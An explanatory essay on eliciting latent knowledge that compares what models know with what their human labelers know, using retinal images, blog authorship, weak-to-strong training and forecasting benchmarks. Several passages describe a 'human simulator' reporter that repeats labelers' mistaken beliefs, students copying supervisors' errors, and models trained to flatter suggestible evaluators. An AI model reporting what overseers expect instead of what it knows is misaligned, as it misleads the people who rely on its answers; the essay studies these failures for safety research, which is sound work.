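Ophthalmologists routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network on nearly 1.8 million such photographs and found that it could tell men's eyes from women's. Given one randomly chosen photograph from each sex, it scored the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97), compared with 50% for guessing. Ophthalmologists don't learn to do this, and they had not known that it could be done.

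Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter to a journal, noted that the result had captivated many ophthalmologists and that nobody had yet replicated it. Later groups found the signal, though mostly a weaker one. They include Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, and Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*.

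| Study | Retinal photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 for training | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 for training | 0.93 |
| Munk and colleagues | 135,667 in all | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 for training | 0.68 and 0.79 on two test sets |

The size of the training set explains part of the spread. The patients matter too, since Munk's group used nearly as many photographs as Korot's but took them from a mixed clinical population. A 2024 review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, reports that the accuracy of Korot's model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from outside its original dataset. Some of what these networks learn may therefore be specific to the images they were trained on, though far from all of it.

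Finding out what these models pick up has been slow. The usual tool is a saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to the output. Poplin's group found that their maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of samples, and the blood vessels in 71%. But a saliency map shows only where the signal is, not whether the disc matters for its size, color or the sharpness of its edge.

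Yamashita and colleagues instead started with about 40 measurements that clinicians already knew how to make. Combined, these predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper from the same line of work. Women's retinas were greener and bluer, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the arteries ran closer to the center of vision. Delavari and colleagues object that the group ran all 40 tests on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. They also point out that measurements drawn from clinical knowledge may be unrelated to the features a network uses.

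Delavari's group therefore took their hypotheses from a neural network. They made saliency maps and altered photographs step by step to raise the network's "male" or "female" score. Pushing an image toward "male" added thick blood vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc. From these images they derived 14 features to measure and tested them on 100 new photographs, where 9 differed between men and women. Since about one test in 20 comes out positive by chance even when there is no real difference, they repeated the promising tests on another 400 photographs, with a correction for multiple testing. Five differences held up. In men, the area around the disc was darker, the vessels covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the vessel network had more branches, more nodes and a greater total length.

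These differences are real but small. The largest, in the number of nodes, has an effect size of 0.3, meaning the male and female averages lie 0.3 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow a bell curve, that measurement alone gives an AUC of 0.58. All five together would give about 0.65 if they were independent, which they aren't, because three of them describe the same network of vessels. Poplin's model reached an AUC of 0.97, so the five features account for a modest part of the signal. They also came from a simpler, less accurate network, which Delavari's group used because its pictures were easier to interpret.

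People can learn some of this knowledge. In the journal version, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari's group taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognize the new features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people with no training in the field. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63. That figure compares the improvement with the spread of scores, so it can be large even when accuracy after training is moderate. The gap between the model and the best expert shrank because researchers studied the model and told the experts what to look for.

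In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive. The paper compares this to chess, Go and shogi, where a system reliably suggests excellent moves but the reasons often remain unclear.

### A candidate finding about diabetic eyes

Sex is a convenient test case but has little clinical use, since patients usually know theirs. A more ambitious goal is to learn about disease from a network's internals. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) tried this for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness, in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Doctors don't take a patient's sex into account when they diagnose or treat the condition, apart from considerations during pregnancy.

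They selected 2,967 photographs of patients with the disease and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and long-term blood sugar. They trained two networks to predict sex and got AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 on photographs held back for testing. The saliency maps highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, in women's eyes, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's. In the group's earlier work on healthy eyes, the maps had highlighted the same structures in both sexes. Because of this contrast, they hypothesized that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the advanced form, in which new vessels grow.

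The claim would be new to the field if true, but the validation so far covers only its first step. Tests on held-out photographs show that the networks can predict sex in diabetic eyes, but not that the disease takes a different course in men and women. Delavari's group acknowledge that a saliency map can't identify which lesions a network uses, and they ask for further research. They had checked their claims about healthy eyes on 400 photographs, but this study has no equivalent check. The dataset also can't show which sex reaches the advanced form more often, because the group matched the men and women in it for severity.

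Another possible explanation has nothing to do with diabetes. In their 2023 preprint, Delavari and colleagues describe another group's study of sex prediction, which used a network designed to be easier to interpret. In that study, the optic disc supplied evidence mostly for "male" and the macula mostly for "female", the same split that the 2025 paper attributes to the disease. Applying the interpretable network to both healthy and diabetic eyes would be an easy way to check. Until somebody does that, or follows patients over time, the finding is worth investigating but is not something a doctor should act on.

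### What a reporter attached to these models would have to do

On the first of the four questions, the model holds an answer that the reference human lacks in both domains, even if that human is the best expert. Ophthalmologists still did no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a retinal image when Delavari's group tested them, before teaching them the new features. The retinal evidence is clearer, because hospital records give each patient's sex independently of the network and the doctor. In chess, AlphaZero's strength shows that its judgment is better than a champion's overall, but not that it is right about a given puzzle.

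Some questions for these models, such as "Is this patient male?" and "Is it better to put the bishop on g5?", mean the same thing to everybody. Questions about a model's reasons are harder to put in human terms. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what connects their two example puzzles for AlphaZero. They linked the underlying concept to familiar ones such as gaining space, but they expect any description in existing words to sound like ideas players already have. If a player asked "What's the idea here?", an honest translator might have nothing better to offer than the list of moves.

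On the third question, whether the model can predict the human's answer, both domains differ sharply from language models. AlphaZero trained without human games, and the retinal networks have learned nothing about ophthalmologists. A human simulator attached to either would have to learn how people answer from the training labels alone, whereas in a language model it could use what the model has already learned about people. When the question is a patient's sex, the translator only has to read off the network's own output.

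This limits what an experiment could show. If a reporter for AlphaZero answered honestly about positions that its labelers misjudge, the result would be weak evidence about language models, where simulating the labeler is much easier. A dishonest reporter would be more informative, since it would have learned to imitate people despite starting with no model of them. A model trained on both chess and English would be a fairer test, but it would bring back the text about human opinions whose absence made these systems attractive.

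The two domains also differ in how a simulator would fail. An ophthalmologist without special training knows that she can't tell a patient's sex from a retina, so a reporter that copied her would give no answer or a guess, and its owner would notice. The grandmaster who put his bishop on e3 chose a natural move based on good general principles, and a reporter that copied him would give a sensible-sounding answer that AlphaZero's search contradicts. Chess is therefore closer to the SmartVault, where the labeler is sure of the wrong answer.

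On the fourth question, neither Schut's group nor Delavari's trained a reporter to answer in words, so neither tested whether such a reporter would be honest. The closest thing to a reporter in either study is a person who has looked at the model's examples. A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the chess study to eliciting latent knowledge, citing Burns's argument that ways of finding concepts without human labels should still work on superhuman systems. The chess study supports that argument in part, because it found directions in the network without labels and turned them into puzzles that champions could perhaps learn from. But puzzles don't answer a direct question, such as an owner asking whether the diamond is still there.

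Schut and colleagues also cite work on explaining chess in natural language, including a system called ChessGPT. Fluent commentary wouldn't show whether such a system is a direct translator or a human simulator, because it could produce the commentary by predicting what an annotator would write. A test would need to train on labels from players weaker than the engine, using only positions they judge correctly, and then score the results on positions they misjudge. Solved endgames would supply ground truth that doesn't depend on any engine's evaluation.

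The retina may offer an easier version of the test. Ophthalmologists who guess a patient's sex make only random mistakes. Those who have learned the five features make mistakes that a simulator could copy, because they misclassify men whose vessels branch sparsely and women whose vessels branch richly. If the features are independent, which is an optimistic assumption, a labeler who relied on those five measurements alone would be right about 60% of the time. A network as good as Poplin's would be right about 90% of the time. A direct translator and a human simulator would then give different answers for at least 30% of patients, and the patients' records would show which of the two training had produced.

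## Guessing an author's traits: where a language model outperforms its labelers

Chess engines and retinal networks weren't trained on human text, so they can't test the claim that a model trained on such text learns little that its labelers don't know. Testing it requires a language model that outperforms the people who would label its data. The simplest case resembles the retinal one, except that the model predicts whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post.

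### Five annotators and two blog posts

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model and five people could guess an author's gender. Each question shows two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asks which the man is more likely to have written, so random guessing scores 50%. The posts come from *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which contains the blogs of 19,320 people, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The bloggers' self-reported gender serves as the ground truth. Wen and colleagues wanted to see how much of this ability a model already has after learning only to predict text.

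The five annotators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, but they did poorly.

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Annotators, on 48 pairs meant as training examples | 53.8% |
| Annotators, on 100 test pairs | 60% |
| Model given labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model | 77.0% |
| Model given labels it chose itself | 79.7% |
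| Model given true labels | 80.5% |

The model also did clearly worse with the annotators' 48 labels than with its own, though Wen and colleagues plot this result without giving the number.

These annotators were right on 60% of pairs and the model on 80%, so a direct translator and a perfect simulator of the annotators would disagree on at least 20% of pairs. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the two would disagree on 44%.

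It's less clear what the model learned from the annotators' labels. Five people labeling 48 pairs gives 240 labels, and 53.8% accuracy fits 129 correct ones. Random guessing would get at least that many right about one time in seven. The model may have done badly because it imitated the annotators, or because their labels contained almost no information about the task. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, and the model would be a human simulator only under the first.

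### Labels that predict one another

To do without human labels, Wen and colleagues let the model label the examples itself and look for a set of labels that fit together. They call the method internal coherence maximization. It scores a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ as

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. The method hides each example's label in turn, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and measures the probability the model gives the hidden label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

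Suppose, for illustration, that the model can recover each hidden label with a probability of 0.8 if the labels follow a concept it understands, and 0.5 if the labels are scrambled. With 160 examples, the sum of log probabilities is about −36 for the first set and −111 for the second, so the method favors the first. But labeling every example "true" would score better still, because the model would soon predict "true" with near certainty. The contradiction count rules this out, because posts A and B can't each be more likely than the other to be by a man.

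Trying every possible labeling would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. Then it picks another example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. If the score goes up, it keeps the change. If the score goes down, it usually discards the change, and does so more often as the search goes on. It can also relabel earlier examples to correct mistakes, and even starting with eight wrong labels does only moderate damage.

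The score does not measure truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups the method with debate between models and with bootstrapping, in which a model learns from its own earlier answers. All of them favor behavior that is jointly likely under the pretrained model, which amounts to choosing the labels that take the fewest bits to describe using that model. The method therefore finds the truth if "what is true" is the shortest description that fits the examples, but if "what most people would say" is shorter, it finds that instead. So removing the human labels removes the labelers' influence on training, but not the human opinions already in the model.

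Wen and colleagues show the same dependence with a task they designed to make the method fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem would lead it to that rule.

Their other results are less useful for ELK than they look. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, the model's labels gave 68.0% accuracy and labels from individual people gave 65.5%. But the "correct" answers are majority votes of four people. A model that predicted the typical person's choice would do well, so the higher score needn't reflect any knowledge that people lack. The blog task doesn't have this problem because its correct answers come from the bloggers' own statements.

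### What happened when others repeated it

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reused the same data in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The pretrained model got about 75% on the blog task without labels, about 10 points more than in the original study, and about 78% with true labels. The researchers aren't sure why their results differ from the original study's, but they suspect the wording of the prompts. The original prompts ended with a stray space, and Llama models, which both studies used, tend to predict a number after one.

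So a clever method could gain only about three points. A simple form of bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next, was enough to match the true labels. The original method did badly when Shrivastava and colleagues ran its published code with the same settings. On the blog task, its label accuracy peaked near 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. A commenter on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, who was also replicating the work, thought consistency between labels mattered much more than mutual predictability.

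These findings weaken the case for the method, but they add to the evidence for a knowledge gap. If a model gets 75% without any help, its lead over annotators at 60% can't be an artifact of one fragile algorithm. Even if all five annotators always made the same mistakes, the standard error of their 60% on 100 test pairs would be about 5 points, well below the 15-point difference.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the apparent ceiling depends on how many true labels the model is trained on. On two other datasets, increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised the accuracy of fine-tuning on true labels by roughly 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Larger training sets probably teach the model something new, so it is hard to tell how much of a ceiling set by training on true labels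 reflects what the model already knew.

The more serious problem arises when truth isn't the most prominent pattern in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to study this case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several kinds of unsupervised methods, including some that read a model's activations, as well as methods that train on easy labeled examples and are intended to generalize to hard ones.

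In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school math problem from two options, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when its tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the model notices somebody's agreement more than it notices punctuation. This is a problem for ELK, where the owner wants the truth in exactly those cases where somebody believes something else.

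Results were worse in a test on political statements. All the methods except one group produced labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

A company that wants a model to spot malicious code will have mostly harmless code to train on. When 99% or all of the training examples were harmless, almost no method could separate malicious code from harmless code well (AUC of 0.75 or lower). The exception, which had learned only from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with the larger of the two models in the study but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The methods were also about as confident about contested political values as about arithmetic, so their confidence was little help in spotting questions that had no answer the model could know.

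Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to show that the method had picked out something else. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies Wen's algorithm to moral judgments, where people hold competing frameworks and correct labels are difficult to construct. If the model and its annotators disagreed there, it would be hard to show that the model's judgment was better.

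### Strong models that learn from weak ones

An older line of work keeps the bad labels and measures how much harm they do. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed an experiment that needs no human labelers. They worked at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family. A small model played the part of the human and a large one played the part of the more capable AI system:

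1. Train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. It is the weak supervisor.
2. Train the large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see what it could have achieved. This is the ceiling.

The result they report is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

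If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or two thirds. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's labels would also score 60% and recover none of them.

A high figure can also mean that training had little left to recover. On the blog task, if the annotators are the supervisor at 60% and Shrivastava's 78% is the ceiling, the pretrained model's 75% recovers 83% of the gap without further training. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could answer many of their language questions well after seeing only five examples in a prompt.

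In nearly every setting, the student outperformed its supervisor. How far it did so varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the supervisor is nearly as strong |
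| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The weakest results were on the task closest to how companies train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback alone would probably not work well for models much more capable than people.

Burns and colleagues named the human simulator as the failure that concerned them, and tested for it by measuring how often students agreed with their supervisors. A student that always answered correctly would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor on exactly 60% of questions. Any agreement above that has to come from shared mistakes. They found that plain training often raised agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, on every kind of task and at every model size.

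For yes/no questions, the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats follows from three numbers. With supervisor accuracy $w$, student accuracy $s$ and agreement $a$, it is

$$e = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-s}{2(1-w)}$$

If the 60% supervisor and the 80% student agree on 70 questions out of 100, the student repeats 15 of the supervisor's 40 errors, or 37.5%, and corrects the other 25. The student might have made some of those 15 mistakes anyway, so this figure may slightly overstate the copying. Burns and colleagues plot the share of repeated errors for each pair of models but don't give one overall rate. They were surprised that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although larger students had more capacity to learn them.

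More training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

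One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers even when the labels disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student repeated fewer errors. In a few cases, the student's accuracy was higher than its rate of agreement with its supervisor, which by the formula above means it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. The reward did not help in every case, and it hurt slightly when the student was not much stronger than its supervisor.

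Burns and colleagues had two reservations of their own, and both mean that the results may be too optimistic.

The student models were trained on a great deal of human text but had not learned to predict small language models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may find it much easier to simulate a human supervisor than GPT-4 found it to simulate a small model. On the third of the four questions, the experiment pairs a student with a labeler it can't predict well, which leaves out much of what makes the human simulator a threat. Follow-up tests with artificial mistakes support this concern, since students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

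The other reservation is that the tested knowledge was probably already in the training text, at least indirectly. Simple science questions, for example, appear on web forums with their answers. A future model may know things that no text states, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues offer some evidence against this worry from image models. A student that had learned from pictures without any labels performed much better than AlexNet, the older network that supervised it.

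The first reservation applies less to the blog task, because real people wrote the labels, but the second still applies. Bloggers mention their husbands and girlfriends, and a lot of text on the web has an author's name on it, so a model that predicts text has had many chances to learn how men and women tend to write.

Later theoretical work supports Burns and colleagues on overtraining. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalize well and express sensible confidence, and the student has to stop training before it fits the supervisor's labels too closely. We don't yet know how these methods perform when truth isn't the most noticeable feature, because Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training. Some researchers create a knowledge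 gap by fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers only when the context contains a marker, but these errors are artificial.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

The August 2026 paper *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a way to use bad labels. Each training example comes with a note about the evaluator who judged it, such as how biased or gullible they are. After training, the developer writes a note describing an ideal evaluator, better than any in the training data. The developer hopes that the model has learned to please whichever evaluator the note describes, and so will try to please this one.

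In the first experiment, a small language model was trained on political articles with a strong or moderate slant, each with a note naming the slant. When the note at test time was "unbiased", a label that never appeared in training, the model's answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time. Training on the same articles without notes gave 49.8%, and shuffling the notes gave 49.4%, so the content of the notes helped. But the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the notes limited the damage from bad data and did not bring out any ability the model had not already shown. The grader was another model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles.

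In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum and the model said whether it was correct. The reward was 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5, for wrongly accepting it. The note presented $s$ as the evaluator's suggestibility. At test time, the note gave a suggestibility of zero. The model then accepted wrong answers in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% without notes, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs, of which six learned to use the notes and three stayed as agreeable as before.

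This is closer to ELK, but the design makes the problem easier than it would be for the SmartVault's owner. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earned more reward than accepting it, so the model was trained to answer honestly under fairly strict evaluators and had to extend the pattern only a little. The evaluators also always knew the right sum and differed only in how much they rewarded flattery. In the SmartVault, even the most careful labeler sees a diamond on the screen. A harder test would use evaluators of varying skill who all miss the same kind of error, and check whether a note describing a perfect evaluator gets the model to report that error. Christiano's earlier idea of comparing quick labels with careful ones has the same problem when the careful labels are also wrong.

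### Does it count if a word list does as well?

Five freelancers are not the best human judges of a blog author's traits, and they may be less accurate than a program that counts words. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, trained simple classifiers on the same corpus, years before large language models. The classifiers identified the author's gender 72.0% of the time using only grammatical words and parts of speech, 75.1% using the 1,000 most informative content words, and 76.1% using both. Men used more determiners and prepositions and words such as "software" and "system", while women used more pronouns and words such as "mom" and "love".

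These scores aren't directly comparable to the model's 80%. Argamon's classifiers judged one author at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, 76% on single authors corresponds to about 84% on pairs. But the classifiers used everything an author had posted, 7,250 words on average, while the language model was given individual posts. Running a word-count classifier on Wen's pairs would show which is better and would take little compute. Argamon and colleagues also warn that content words may reflect the particular collection of blogs rather than how men and women write in general.

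Whichever wins, the task doesn't show that a language model knows something no human knows. Anybody can read Argamon's word lists, and an annotator who studied them might well improve, as the ophthalmologists did. So this case is consistent with the premise that current models know little beyond humanity's pooled knowledge.

As with the tone of French sentences, though, the two reporters can still disagree, because a simulator would copy these annotators, who were close to guessing. A good classifier in the literature doesn't change their labels. In practice, an owner who knows about the classifier can use it to write better labels, which removes the problem. The dangerous questions are those on which the model outperforms the labeler and the owner has no such tool, but an experiment needs a task with a known answer.

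The question of whether a man or a woman wrote a post is easy to put in human terms, but an honest answer would usually be a probability. A model that is right 80% of the time is relying on a tendency, which doesn't settle who wrote the post. A translator's answer of "probably a man, about 70%" would therefore describe the model's state better than "a man".

It's less certain whether a language model could predict the annotators' mistakes. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, asked large numbers of people to guess age and gender from tweets and found that their guesses were not always accurate. If people rely on stereotypes, their mistakes follow a pattern, and a model trained on a lot of human text has probably learned those stereotypes. If Wen's annotators were mostly guessing at random, there was no pattern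 to predict. Checking whether the five annotators made the same mistakes would help distinguish these two cases.

Wen's experiment with the annotators' labels is close to the test needed for the fourth question, because it gave a model human labels and scored it against the truth. But it lacks a count of how often the model gave the annotators' answer when they were wrong. The 100 test pairs already have five human answers each, so one could take the pairs that most annotators got wrong and check whether the model that learned from human labels gives the annotators' answer more often than the pretrained model does. There are probably around 40 such pairs, enough to detect only a large effect, but a few hundred more would not cost much. As with the chess positions, the model should train only on pairs that its labelers judged correctly.

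## Forecasts of results that nobody has yet seen

A model that guesses a blogger's gender may be drawing on something people have already worked out. But when a model estimates the probability of an event next month, no person or text has the answer yet, and researchers can later score both the model's forecast and people's forecasts against the outcome.

Only live forecasting strictly involves results that nobody has yet seen. In the best-known studies of scientific forecasting, somebody already had the result, so the researchers had to show that the model hadn't seen it.

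### Predicting what an experiment found

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases" throughout. Fifteen language models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average, and 171 neuroscientists did so 63.4% of the time. The human score rose to 66.2% when the team counted only answers from the fifth of people who rated themselves most expert on an item.

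With those accuracies, a direct translator and a perfect simulator of the experts would disagree on at least 18% of the pairs, and on about 42% if their errors are independent. How hard people found a pair correlated only weakly with how hard models found it (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another). This suggests independent errors, but each pair had only about five human answers, and the noise from so few answers lowers the correlation.

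The 63.4% is also the score of individual experts. If five experts each had an independent 63.4% chance of being right on every pair, their majority vote would be right about 74% of the time. The models would still beat such a panel, but by less than half their margin over individual experts. Real experts share blind spots, so a real panel would probably score below 74%.

Luo's group ran several checks for leakage. One compares how well an ordinary compression program shrinks a passage with how well the model predicts it. A passage that compresses poorly but that the model predicts easily is probably memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, and the test abstracts didn't. But for models whose training data is public, scientific articles in the training set looked much like articles outside it, so this check can't rule out that a model saw an abstract once. Two other checks are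 more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, whose preprints were more likely to be in the training data, than on later ones. And a small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience, without preprints or the test items, also beat the experts.

None of these checks covers hints in the abstract itself. Scientists write an abstract's background sentences after they know the result, and the wording may hint at it. The experts read the same sentences, but a language model may be better at detecting such hints.

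Luo's group did not ask the models questions. They computed how probable the wording of each version was under each model and counted the more probable version as the model's choice. This measures the predictor directly, without a reporter, so the study shows that the models have the knowledge but not that they would state it when asked. Models tuned for conversation scored about 2 to 4 points lower than their untuned counterparts, even on this measure.

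In the main social science study, *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments, each on a nationally representative sample of Americans. The final version, which Ashwini Ashokkumar led and *Nature* published in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. An effect is how much something, such as a message, changes people's average answer. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to respond as a sample of Americans would under each condition of an experiment, then took the difference between the simulated averages.

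In the working paper, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. The published version reports accuracy close to that of pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, which is the main check against leakage. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

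GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't measure. If three messages shift opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points and the model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is still a perfect 1. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar tie with experts on one large experiment. The correlations were 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. So the clear lead over humans comes from neuroscience, where the comparison was with individuals, and GPT-4 did only about as well as humans whose forecasts were pooled.

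### Live tournaments

Live questions avoid the problem of leakage. Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting contests on such questions, reported in February 2026 that people still forecast better than AI systems. It projected that AI systems could pass its general community by April and its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with strong records, by mid-2027.

The gap narrowed faster than that. In a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten Pros on 99 shared questions, and hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative numbers favor the Pros, the bot team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros were closer on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually,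 nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that an AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it lasts only four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over years.

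The other main benchmark is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters on its tests. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute acknowledges this and plans a new round for fall 2026.

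Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants see each question's crowd price in advance, which bears directly on the two reporters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates that an entrant who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.9, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. The system that the institute ranked above the superforecasters does beat the price when tested alone, which Dominus thinks is fair because others had singled it out beforehand.

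An entrant that repeats the crowd's price is the simplest kind of human simulator, and it would match or beat about three quarters of the leaderboard. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of whether a system reports its own view. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't show how a system arrived at it, since outside entrants don't publish their prompts and may have looked up a live price.

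### Asking one model for two forecasts

A cleaner test is to ask the same model for its own probability and for the probability it expects a human crowd to give, then score both. The two can differ even on settled questions. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example that if 10% of people think the Earth is flat, the chance that it is flat isn't 10%.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model forecasts 0.8 and predicts that the crowd will forecast 0.4.

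| | Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 0.8 | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Model's prediction of the crowd | 0.4 | (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the event happens, the model's own forecast takes a smaller penalty than the crowd's, but this is very weak evidence that the model's forecast was better. Even if the crowd's forecast of 0.4 was exactly right, the event would still happen four times in ten, and the model would look better each time.

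Averages over many questions are another matter. If an event has a true chance $p$ and someone forecasts $f$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (p-f)^2$$

If an event has probability $p$ and a forecaster gives it $f$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$. The first term is due to chance and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is smallest at $f=p$, so the score rewards honest forecasts. If the model's forecast is right and the crowd's is off by $d$, the model's expected lead is $d^2$ per question. Chance moves the lead on each question by much more than that, so the lead reaches twice its standard error only after about $16p(1-p)/d^2$ questions.

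| Crowd | Model, correct | Expected lead per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 384 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 1,584 |

Even with that many questions, about half of all such tests would fall short of two standard errors by chance. The questions also have to be independent, because fifty questions about one war provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones. Metaculus's 99 shared questions gave an interval wide enough to include a modest advantage for either side.

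Done properly, the test would go like this:

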